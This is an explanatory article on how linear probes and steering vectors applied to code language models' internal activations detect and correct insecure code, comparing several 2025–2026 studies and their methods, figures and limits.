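# Probes and steering vectors for finding failure modes in code language models

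## Code models, probes and steering vectors

A code model is a language model that people use to read or write code, whether or not its developers specialised it for that. It computes with long lists of numbers, which a researcher who has a copy of the model can record as it runs. Two techniques start from these recordings. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property of the code, such as being insecure, can be read from the numbers. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the researcher adds to the model's own while it writes, to see whether the code changes. Both techniques come from general research on neural networks. In code models, they might reveal errors that are hard to find from the output alone, and might correct some of them.

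### How often the code is insecure

Much of this research concerns security, because a program can easily work as intended and still be insecure, and ordinary testing gives little warning of this. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separates functional correctness, which means that a program turns its inputs into the intended outputs, from security correctness, which means that it protects data and keeps running under attack.

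Recent measurements of the gap between working and secure code range from an eighth of programs to most of them. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started with 150 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in real projects. They created 450 tasks by removing the code around each flaw at three sizes, from a single function to a whole source tree. Six AI coding agents wrote the missing code from a specification that never mentions security. Hidden functional tests checked whether the code worked, and a second hidden set attacked the running program. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but passed both sets on only 16.4% to 25.1%.

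The team also reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's changed by about one point. For most of these models, then, part of the shortfall occurs because they can write safer code but don't unless asked. This gives some reason to examine the models' internals.

Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already made mistakes, and for most of the set they favoured hard cases, so these figures do not describe everyday code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used 119 short tasks in five programming languages and collected 100 programs per task from each of 32 models. Among the newest models, the share of programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Veracode (2026),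 which sells code scanning, reported in October that 38% of the code from 18 models was vulnerable, down from 44% in its previous round. It tested only four types of flaw, and its published table gives a syntax score alongside the security score, but no functional test results. The much-quoted figure of about 40% for GitHub Copilot is from 2021 and is out of date.

The usual measure of how often a model writes insecure code is the vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs that a checking tool flags as vulnerable. This rate depends on the set of tasks and, to a large extent, on the tool. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a comparison on Copilot's code in which CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it, found the flaw in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 73.84%. Functional correctness should be measured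 alongside the vulnerability rate, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. Researchers judge functional correctness by running tests or, less reliably, by asking another model.

Probing and steering require access to a model's internals, so most studies use much smaller models than the ones above. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. Before any intervention, the model's vulnerability rate ranged from 5.9% to 64.7%, depending on the type of flaw.

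### A flaw in a program, a failure mode in a model

Researchers name types of flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list that the American research organisation MITRE maintains. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, where a web page runs text that an attacker supplied. CWE-502 is deserialization of untrusted data, where a program rebuilds objects from a file without checking the file's contents.

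Kimi-K3, one of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested, produced an example of CWE-502 when it rebuilt an import service. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because the loader it called accepts any class name in the uploaded file. This is a vulnerability, meaning a single flaw in one program, and a programmer can fix it by calling a safer loader.

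A failure mode is a kind of situation in which a model regularly gives bad output. It is a property of the model, so fixing one program does not remove it. When the team's security experts read 20 failed attempts per model, they found that Kimi-K3 tends to leave out any defence that the specification does not spell out, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduces the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but this is the right kind of diagnosis because it names a condition and predicts what will happen when that condition recurs.

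The condition can be narrow. For CWE-347, improper checking of a cryptographic signature, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, pooled across all their models, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library does not decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, so almost every Python program names one. Other failure modes hardly depend on circumstances. For log injection (CWE-117), where an attacker forges log entries by putting a line break in a message, nearly every model wrote the message to the log unchanged, in every language.

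Failure modes also include failures other than security flaws, such as regularly writing incorrect code for some kind of task or giving variables the wrong type. The same internal methods apply to these.

### What there is to read inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

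Each layer adds to the vectors and does not replace them. Call a token's vector h. As Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, write it out, a layer does two things in turn:

h′ = h + (the summed outputs of the layer's attention heads)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

An attention head is one of several parallel units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, heads can add information about a variable set ten lines earlier to the vector at a closing bracket. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Researchers also call the output of a single head an activation.

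Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A 300-token program produces about 39 million numbers in the residual stream alone, so anyone trying to read information from them has to choose where to look.

### Probes and directions

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers that measure a temperature at many places without changing it. The network stays frozen; only the probe learns. For a property with two values, such as secure and insecure, the probe is

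p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the researcher labels secure code 1, p is the estimated probability that the code is secure, and flipping the signs of w and b gives the probability that it is insecure. Alain and Bengio's formula, softmax(Wh + b), covers any number of classes. With two classes, only the difference between the two rows of W matters, and the formula reduces to the one above. Training such a probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

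A probe can overfit, though. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained each of their probes on roughly 50 to 150 examples, while the activations of a model like Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have 3,584 dimensions. At that ratio, a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when measured on programs that weren't in its training set.

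The simplest way to get a direction for steering needs no classifier at all. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

v = mean(h | secure) − mean(h | insecure)

The vector v is the difference in means. The examples are usually contrastive pairs, two pieces of code for the same task that differ mainly in one property, such as a vulnerable function and its fix. Pairing makes subject matter, length and style largely cancel in the subtraction. Any other systematic difference within the pairs also ends up in v. For example, if the fixed version is always a few lines longer, v points partly towards longer code.

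Steering then adds the direction to the activations while the model generates:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and the model's weights don't change. A negative α pushes the model towards insecure code. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) started this line of work in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, using single pairs of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the result to other prompts' activations to make the continuations friendlier. Nina Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged such differences over many contrastive pairs, and Yan and Yao treat this as the standard method.

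### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (4, 1) for secure programs and (1, 2) for insecure ones. The difference in means would be v = (4 − 1, 1 − 2) = (3, −1).

To classify a program, project its activation onto v. The secure mean scores 3·4 − 1·1 = 11 and the insecure mean 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. A threshold halfway between them is 6. Written as a probe, this is w = (3, −1) and b = −6, which gives p ≈ 0.993 at the secure mean and p ≈ 0.007 at the insecure one. (A trained probe would generally settle on a somewhat different w, because it also takes into account how the programs scatter around their means.)

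Adding v once to the insecure mean steers it to the secure mean: (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1). Adding half of v gives (2.5, 1.5), which is on the threshold. Adding three times v overshoots to (10, −1), which has a score of 31 and is far from the activations of any ordinary program. The later layers were never trained on activations like that, which is one reason strong steering tends to produce broken code.

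However, the means do not show how much the programs in each class vary. Suppose the secure programs are (6, 1) and (2, 1), and the insecure ones are (3, 2) and (−1, 2). The means are the same as before, but the secure programs now score 17 and 5 and the insecure ones 7 and −5, so the threshold of 6 misclassifies two of the four. AUROC, a common measure of a probe's quality, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If secure is the positive class, the secure program scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a secure and an insecure program, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

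### The assumption behind the arithmetic

Both formulas rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which Wendlinger and colleagues split into two claims. The first is that a model's activations decompose into features one can understand independently, and the second is that each feature corresponds to a direction. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A good deal of evidence supports it for simple concepts, but it is much less obvious that "secure" is a simple concept. A missing bounds check and an unverified signature look very different in code, and a model might represent them along quite separate directions, or not represent them as directions at all.

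A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, which it can do only if the concepts' directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. (Some researchers try to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many rarely active features without using labels.) Because of the overlap, steering towards "secure" also shifts other concepts slightly, and a larger α makes those shifts larger. Wendlinger and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who steers for security must also measure whether the code still parses and works.

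### Layer, token position and strength

Every study has to choose where in the model to probe, where to apply steering vectors and how strongly, and these choices differ enough to make results difficult to compare.

The best layer for a probe is not necessarily the best layer for steering. Yu and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and kept the one with the lowest loss. In Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, the deepest layers were the easiest to read with a probe. Turner and colleagues tested a steering vector for the topic of weddings at each layer of GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. It declined at later layers, plausibly because a vector added late has few layers left to act on it.

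The choice of token matters as much. Yu and colleagues read the activation at the last token, after the model has processed all the code. Yan and Yao average over every token of the model's response. Averaging gives a steadier reading, but if the flaw is in a single call, most of the averaged tokens have little to do with it. Both methods need the finished code, so a probe meant to predict a failure before the code is written has to read an earlier token. In steering, Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some positions, while Yu and colleagues can add theirs at every new token.

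Papers don't measure steering strength in a common unit, so a strength of 3 in one paper can't be compared directly with a strength of 3 in another. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference by a coefficient that is typically below 15. Yan and Yao first divide the vector by the standard deviation of the activations, so a strength of 3 means a shift of roughly three standard deviations. Yu and colleagues reduce the strength as the output grows longer, because they found that repeated pushes accumulate and the text loses its meaning. They also apply the push only where a probe flags the current activation as at risk. Because researchers can adjust all these settings until the results look good, they should report results on tasks they didn't use for tuning.

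### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from the activations, but the model might not use that property.

Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. The random transformations had put the image into a form that suited a linear classifier, though the network made no use of it. Alain and Bengio also point out that a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. So a probe that succeeds deep in a code model shows that information already present in the source code is in a convenient form at that layer, which may or may not matter to the layers above.

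Suppose that in the two-dimensional example, the later layers use only the second number to choose between a safe and an unsafe function call. The first number still separates the two means well, so a probe will give it a large weight. Adding (3, 0) to the insecure mean moves it to (4, 2) and raises its score to 10, well above the threshold of 6, so the probe classifies the code as secure. The model still writes the same unsafe call because the second number hasn't changed.

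Interventions address the other question, whether changing an activation changes the output, but their results can also be misread. In the same example, steering with the full vector (3, −1) would work, but only because of the −1. Someone who saw only the improvement might credit the 3, which had no effect. A large change to the activation can also lower the vulnerability rate through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, for instance by making it write less code.

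Knocking out a component is a closer test of what it normally contributes. In a knockout, researchers set one attention head's output to zero and measure how far the model's preference for the secure version shifts. Yan and Yao ran knockouts alongside their probes for this reason, and found almost no relation between how well a head's output reveals insecure code and how much that head influences that preference.

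## Probes that read security flaws in existing code

The simplest way to test a security probe is to run it on existing code. The labels usually come from security fixes in open-source projects, with the function before the fix labeled vulnerable and the function after it labeled secure.

Probes can detect vulnerable code, usually better than the same model does when asked whether the code is vulnerable. The size of this advantage depends heavily on how the question is asked. It is also unclear how much the probes detect the flaws themselves, because repaired code tends to differ from unrepaired code in other ways too.

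### Probing against prompting

Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether code models that fail to spot vulnerabilities lack the knowledge, or have it but don't express it when prompted. They used SVEN, a set of functions from before and after security fixes that Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023. It covers nine types of flaw. The examples of path traversal, operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection are mostly in Python. Those of the other five types, such as reading past the end of a buffer or following a null pointer, are mostly in C. The team trained a separate probe for each type on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open code models.

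Their prompt described the type of flaw, showed two vulnerable and two secure examples from the same data, and asked whether the next function had that flaw, yes or no. Half the test functions were vulnerable, so guessing gives 50%. The prompted models scored 51% (3B), 49% (7B) and 40% (14B), while the probes scored 69%, 79% and 82%. (The paper's main table and its appendix swap the labels of two kinds of probe, so the plain probe's scores may instead be 72%, 76% and 78%. The gap is large either way.)

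The probes in that comparison read activations from an input that included the four examples. When the team fed the models the code alone, the probes' accuracy fell to 66%, 68% and 75%. So the examples made the activations easier to classify, even though the models' own answers stayed at chance.

This comparison was not entirely fair. The 14B model's 40% is below guessing because 27% of its replies contained no usable answer, and Yu and colleagues counted those as wrong. About 55% of the usable replies were correct.

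The threshold is a larger problem. The team also prompted the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, for which they report no probe. On the five C types it almost always answered that the code was secure, so it caught 0% to 2% of the vulnerable functions and cleared 99% to 100% of the fixed ones. A model could give every vulnerable function a higher probability of "yes" than its fix and still score 50%, if that probability never rose above one half. Training a probe sets the constant b so that the threshold falls between the two classes, but prompting has no such step. The 32B model didn't have this bias on SQL injection, where it caught 99% of the vulnerable functions and cleared 68% of the fixed ones. Its average of about 84% is as good as that of the average probe on the 14B model.

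The probes also had far more labelled data, with 50 to 150 functions per type against four examples in the prompt. Yu and colleagues did not compare them with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text of the code, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The probes' test sets were small, too. Every probe accuracy the team reports for a single type is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that they tested each probe on about ten functions, or ninety in all. With nine correct out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%, so the ranking of types means little. The average gap of 30 points on the 7B model is too large to be luck. But the team split the functions within each type at random and doesn't report keeping each project's functions in the same set, so the same repair, applied to several functions in one project, could appear in both training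 and test sets. The probes, which were trained on labeled activations, beat a short prompt with four examples, but a better prompt might get the same information out of the models.

### An open model that reviews a closed agent's code

The developers of the most widely used coding agents keep the models' weights private, so teams that deploy these agents cannot record their activations. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) proposes that these teams run a second model, one with open weights, over the agent's code. A probe on the second model's activations would give each function a risk score, and functions with high scores would get further review.

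In this set-up, the probe reads the reviewer's activations, not the agent's. It can point to a vulnerability in the agent's code, but it gives no direct information about what happened inside the agent while the agent was writing it.

Wiryadi trained one probe for each of five models: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Devstral-Small and Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe was trained on all four of SVEN's Python flaw types together. Each code repository went entirely into either training or testing, which prevents the leakage that was possible in Yu and colleagues' setup. Wiryadi searched over layers and ways of combining the tokens' activations. Taking the highest value of each dimension across all tokens worked best for four of the five models, while a variant using windows of 16 tokens worked best for Qwen 14B. Unlike an average, the highest value can preserve the trace of a single flawed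 call. The best layer ranged from 7 in DeepSeek-Coder to 21 in Qwen 14B and Devstral. On 152 held-out SVEN functions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85.

The harder test used PatchEval, a collection of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in real projects. Wiryadi removed every case with any of the four training labels, which left 234 Python vulnerabilities of types absent from the probes' training data. In 147 of these, the fix changed a single function. Without retraining, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its fix in 61% to 67% of those cases, where guessing gives 50%. The effect is modest, and the two weakest confidence intervals have lower bounds just under 53%. On the disclosed vulnerabilities whose types overlapped with training, the probes ranked 65% to 80% of cases correctly, so a good part of what they learn is specific to the type.

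Wiryadi's prompting baseline is much better than a plain yes-or-no question. One can take the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word and compute

s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If s is 0.10 for the fixed function and 0.15 for the vulnerable one, the model would answer "no" to both, but s still ranks the vulnerable one higher. Ranking by s therefore avoids the threshold problem. Wiryadi also tested three kinds of prompt: a bare question, a question with a few worked examples, and a request to reason step by step before answering.

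With the bare question, s ranked 34% to 50% of the pairs correctly, and with step-by-step reasoning it ranked 45% to 58% correctly. The probe did better for all five models under all three prompts, but its advantage over step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which also failed to follow the instructions more often than the others. For Qwen 7B, the probe scored 61% and step-by-step reasoning 58%. This 3-point gap is much smaller than the 30-point gap Yu and colleagues found, although the data and the measure also differ.

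The models' written answers used the same word for both functions in 72% to 97% of cases and were right about both in only 1% to 13%.

Wiryadi has not yet tested the method on code that agents wrote. The test cases come from disclosed vulnerabilities in existing projects, and agents may make different mistakes from human programmers. In preliminary runs, the method performed at chance on the types of flaw that occur mainly in C and C++, and Wiryadi leaves open whether the cause was the language, the type of flaw or the small sample. The main result also comes from ranking two versions of one function, which is easier than judging a single program. For single C functions, *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) reports a best AUROC of only 0.648 across eight models.

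### Larger tests on C and C++

Two studies from autumn 2026 found a signal on C with more data than Wiryadi used, so sample size seems a plausible explanation for Wiryadi's failure there.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) trained a probe on 3,789 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a data set of real vulnerabilities, and tested it on 435 later pairs. It used three recent open models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each model read the function along with a description of the project's likely attackers, the warnings of a code scanner and some surrounding code. The probe learns how much weight to give each token of the function and combines four layers, so it is not a plain linear probe. It judged 58.9% to 60.0% of single functions correctly. The models' direct yes-or-no answers to the same prompt scored 7.4 to 8.7 points lower, close to guessing.

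The probe scored 60% on a difficult dataset. VulTriage, a detector that makes three separate calls to a model and reasons for minutes about each function, reached 59.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The probe took only about a second, but it flagged about 40% of the safe functions, enough false alarms to annoy programmers.

In Lbath and Amini's smaller experiments, replacing the learned weights with a plain average over tokens lowered the validation score by 4.2 points, so the evidence probably lies in a few tokens, as Wiryadi's use of the highest value also suggests. Removing everything but the function itself lowered the score by only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. In cross-validation, keeping whole projects out of training lowered the score by 1.3 to 2.7 points. For GLM-5.3-Flash, accuracy was about six points lower on the test set than in cross-validation. PrimeVul's test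 functions are newer than its training functions, so a probe may lose accuracy as code changes.

Models do badly when asked directly whether a function is vulnerable, because the vulnerable and fixed versions share nearly all their text. That shared text determines the verdict, and the few lines that the fix changes rarely alter it. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on pairs of C and C++ functions. Of these, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on both functions in about 80% of pairs, and was right about both in 18%.

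Part of this may be due to the labels. A repaired function can still contain other flaws, so a model that classifies both the original and repaired versions as vulnerable is sometimes correct about both. Yu and colleagues name the specific flaw in their prompt, but Wiryadi, like Cichoń and Dmitruk, asks only whether the code has any vulnerability. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite an earlier audit that found 20% to 71% of the labels in such data sets to be inaccurate. A probe trained on these labels can learn any regularities in them, including ones unrelated to security, whereas a prompted model must infer what "vulnerable" means in the data set.

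Cichoń and Dmitruk compared six open models' direct answers with a linear probe on their activations, averaged over all tokens. No project appeared in both the training and test data. The probe ranked 81% to 82% of 1,000 pairs correctly, compared with 45% to 55% for the probability of "yes" and 50% to 57% for the written verdicts.

| Study | Models | Test code | Layer and tokens | Split | Probe | Same model, asked |
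|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B | SVEN, nine types, Python and C | Layer with lowest loss, last token | Random within each type | 69–82% of functions correct | 40–51% |
| Wiryadi | Five, 7B to 33B | 147 disclosed Python vulnerabilities | Best layer (7 to 21), highest value over tokens | Types absent from training | 61–67% of pairs ranked correctly | 45–58% with reasoning |
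| Lbath and Amini | Three, including Muse-Glimmer-30B | 435 PrimeVul pairs, C and C++ | Four layers at 38–85% of depth, learned token weights | Newer code | 59–60% of functions correct | 7–9 points lower |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | Six, 1.7B to 14B | 1,000 pairs, C and C++ | Each layer, average over tokens | Separate projects | 81–82% of pairs ranked correctly | 45–55% from P(yes) |

Percentages of functions can't be compared with percentages of pairs. Within each row, though, the probe does better, and this holds for several model families and two kinds of programming language.

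*LPASS* (2025) applies linear probes to BERT and Gemma, two general language models, mainly to decide how many layers to cut from a vulnerability detector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) trains small classifiers, such as random forests, on features from a sparse autoencoder instead of on raw activations.

### One security direction across languages

Wendlinger and colleagues compared directions to study whether the model has a single concept of security or many unrelated ones, which a probe's accuracy can't show. They used over 400 synthetic pairs of vulnerable and corrected snippets for each of Python, C/C++ and Java.

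They did not take the difference in means over the code itself. Each prompt shows the model both snippets of a pair, labelled (A) and (B), and asks which one it chooses. The researchers then append one of the two letters as the answer and record the activation at that letter:

v_sec = mean over pairs of [h(letter of the secure snippet) − h(letter of the insecure snippet)]

The secure snippet is (A) in about half the prompts, so the effect of the letter largely cancels out. This design means the researchers don't have to choose a token position. It also means that v_sec describes choosing the safer of two visible snippets, which is not quite the same as reading an insecure one.

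In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for secure and insecure choices separated clearly at layer 15, but not at layers 5 and 25. The team compared the directions for different languages using cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Across five models, the cosine was 0.85 to 0.95 between the Python and C/C++ directions, and 0.58 to 0.88 between the Python and Java directions.

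The shared prompt format alone can't explain this similarity. The team used the same format to build a direction for functional correctness from working programs and copies with small bugs, and that direction's cosine similarity with the Python security direction was only 0.02 to 0.44. Security and correctness therefore seem fairly separate in these models, particularly the general-purpose ones.

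But the snippets for all three languages came from the same synthetic data set. When Wendlinger and colleagues extracted Llama's Python direction from two other data sets, the three versions had cosines of 0.58 to 0.75 with one another at layer 15, so changing the data set moved the direction about as much as changing the language did. The corresponding cosines for StarCoder2, a model specialised for code, were 0.92 to 0.95, which makes a much better case for a common direction in that model. The secure and insecure snippets in the Java pairs also differed in length by about 159 characters on average, and the team suspects that the longer Java samples bring irrelevant concepts into the vector.

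A high cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on Python would work on C. None of these studies tested this directly by training a probe on one language and scoring it on another.

### Telling types of flaw apart

To compare types of flaw, Wendlinger and colleagues fed Llama only the insecure snippets, without the answer letters, and recorded the activation at the last token. They sorted the snippets into four groups: insecure use of eval() (a function that runs text as code), insecure deserialization, improper memory handling and improper input validation. After they compressed the activations to two dimensions, the groups formed visible clusters with some overlap.

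A linear classifier on those two dimensions gave less impressive results. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a type's cases it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, peaked at 0.72 in layer 14. The score was only 0.44 to 0.48 around layers 20 to 25, where the team writes that the types emerge. It was already 0.41 in layer 1, where the model has barely begun to process the text. With four groups of equal size, random guessing would give about 0.25.

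The wording of the code partly identifies the type of flaw, because memory errors occur mainly in C and C++ and eval() appears in the code itself. The middle layers add to this. Compressing the activation to two dimensions discards most of it, so a classifier on the full vector might do considerably better. It would still need a comparison with one that uses only the words.

### Whether models are "aware" of flaws

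Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that code models are often aware of vulnerabilities while they generate them. They base this on the alignment of single tokens with the security direction. For each token x_i of a program, they compute

score_i = cos(v_sec, h_15(x_i))

where h_15 is the activation at layer 15. Their example is a pair of password-hashing functions, a secure one and one that uses MD5, an outdated algorithm. The three tokens with the highest scores all lie in the secure function, and tokens in the MD5 version have strongly negative scores.

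This is one example with no count of similar cases, so it can't support the word "often". The token's negative score could also come from the word "MD5" itself. Programmers' forums and security guides constantly warn against MD5, so a model trained on them will associate the word with insecurity. The token would then score negative whether or not the model had detected the flaw in this program.

Wendlinger and colleagues extracted v_sec at the letters (A) and (B), which supports their claim because the direction can't then just be the vector for a word like "md5". If the letters carry any information about security, the model must have moved it there from the snippets. But that information could still be the sum of many associations with individual words and calls.

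Comparing two programs that use MD5 could help distinguish between the two explanations. One program hashes passwords, for which MD5 is a bad choice, and the other looks for accidental duplicates among one's own files, for which MD5 is harmless. If the model represents the flaw, the MD5 token should have a negative score only in the password program. If the model only associates the word with danger, the scores should be similar in both programs. A missing bounds check is another useful case, because the vulnerable function contains no suspicious word. Wendlinger and colleagues report neither comparison.

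The best available evidence on the weaker explanation comes from Cichoń and Dmitruk. They compared the probe with a baseline that uses only the words in a function, giving rare words more weight (tf-idf). On pairs matched for length, where ranking by character count gets 50% right, the baseline ranked 64% correctly and the probe 78%. The baseline therefore achieved only half of the probe's margin over guessing, so the crudest version of the weaker explanation, that probes only detect telltale words, is probably wrong.

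But they also found that the probe's signal follows the code that a patch adds. Security fixes often add a check, such as a test that an index is within range. A probe could rank most pairs correctly by measuring how many checks a function seems to have, without detecting that any particular check is missing. It would then rate a function full of irrelevant checks as safe. Wiryadi's success on types of flaw not seen in training doesn't rule this out, because fixes for very different flaws add similar-looking checks. Lbath and Amini infer from their probe's results on pairs that it captures the vulnerability itself. The probe labels both functions correctly in 20% to 22% of pairs and reverses the labels in only 2% to 3%. That gap must come from something that differs between the two versions, but this could be the code added by the fix rather than the vulnerability.

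Timing also complicates the claim that the model is aware of the flaw during generation. The model computes the activation at the "md5" token only after it has chosen that token and taken it as input. The scores would be the same if the model encoded the flaw only when processing its own output. Showing that the information was there when the model made the choice would require reading the activation at the previous token.

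## Why matched pairs are easier to tell apart than single programs

Probes do better when they rank a vulnerable function against its fixed version than when they judge one function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, while Lbath and Amini's classified about 60% of single functions correctly, but the two studies used different data and different probes. Melo, Catarino and colleagues, in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, tested both tasks on the same models and found a similar gap. They conclude that code models mainly represent which of two programs is more vulnerable, and only weakly represent whether a single program is vulnerable.

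The gap is real, but a weak signal on top of large differences between programs would produce the same results without any special kind of representation. Part of that signal may reflect the length of the code or the fact that someone edited it, rather than security.

### Three questions about the same models

Melo and colleagues studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder families. All the code was in C. It came from three sets of pairs: 1,618 from DeltaSecommits, which collects security fixes listed in public vulnerability databases, 423 from SVEN, and 4,101 from PreciseBugs, which collects fixes from open-source repositories. (They describe SVEN as synthetic, although other studies describe it as real functions from before and after security fixes.)

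To rank pairs, they used a direction d, the difference in means, this time pointing from secure to vulnerable and scaled to length 1. A pair counts as correctly ordered if (h_vulnerable − h_fixed)·d > 0, meaning the vulnerable version lies further along d than its fix. They computed d on training pairs and tested it on others. For single programs, they trained an ordinary linear probe on activations compressed to 50 dimensions. They also trained probes on vulnerable programs only, with each probe trained to tell two types of flaw apart.

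| Question | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which version in this pair is the vulnerable one? | 87–88% of pairs correct | 50% |
| Is this single program vulnerable? | AUROC 0.648 at best | 0.5 |
| Which of two types of flaw does this vulnerable program have? | Median AUROC 0.877 | 0.5 |

The 87–88% figure comes from layers 3 to 23 on DeltaSecommits. Averages over groups of models were slightly lower, at 83–86%. Results on the other two data sets were within about two points of those on DeltaSecommits.

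The third row is only limited evidence that a model detects security flaws. Code that builds a database query and code that copies bytes into a buffer differ in subject and vocabulary, so a model can separate them without detecting a flaw in either. Scores fall when the subject is similar. Probes that had to tell one kind of memory error from another reached only 0.58 to 0.72.

### How both scores can be right

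Suppose three secure programs project onto d at 1.0, 5.0 and 9.0, and their vulnerable versions project at 1.3, 5.3 and 9.3. Every vulnerable version scores higher than its secure version, so the pair score is 100%.

The AUROC compares every insecure program with every secure one. The insecure program at 1.3 scores higher than one of the three secure programs, the one at 5.3 scores higher than two, and the one at 9.3 scores higher than all three, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. No threshold separates the classes, and the best one misclassifies two of the six programs. With n pairs spaced like this, the AUROC is (n + 1)/(2n), which approaches 0.5 as n grows, while the pair score stays at 100%.

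Most of a probe's score for a program reflects what the function does, how long it is and its coding style. Both versions in a matched pair share this part of the score, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. When a probe scores a single program, that part stays in the score.

If the scores follow normal distributions, two formulas describe the situation. Let δ be the average gap between a vulnerable version and its fix, τ the standard deviation of that gap from pair to pair, and σ the standard deviation of the scores within each class. Then

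share of pairs ordered correctly = Φ(δ/τ)

AUROC = Φ(δ/(√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair score of 87.5% gives δ ≈ 1.15τ, and an AUROC of 0.648 gives δ ≈ 0.54σ. Together they imply that the scores of the two versions have a correlation of about 0.89, which is unsurprising for functions that share most of their text. The best possible accuracy on single programs would be Φ(δ/2σ), or about 61%, close to what Lbath and Amini measured on PrimeVul. This is only a rough calculation, since Melo and colleagues obtained their two scores with different classifiers.

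So an activation that held one noisy risk score for each program would produce both results. The model in these experiments reads each function separately, and the researchers compare two functions afterwards by subtraction. "Relational encoding" is therefore a misleading name for what they found.

The probe might also underestimate how much information a single program provides. The compression to 50 dimensions keeps the directions along which programs differ most, and a small edit may barely change the values along those directions. Using 100 dimensions instead changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, but the full vector has thousands.

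Single programs are hard to judge partly because one function doesn't always contain enough information to show whether it is flawed. *Mono* (2025) calls some security patches undecidable. One of its examples adds a check that prevents a program from reading past the end of a buffer. Whether the check fixes a real flaw or is merely cautious depends on another function that the data set leaves out. Even experts often recognise such a flaw only after they see the patch, which is visible only in a pair.

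### What the checks rule out

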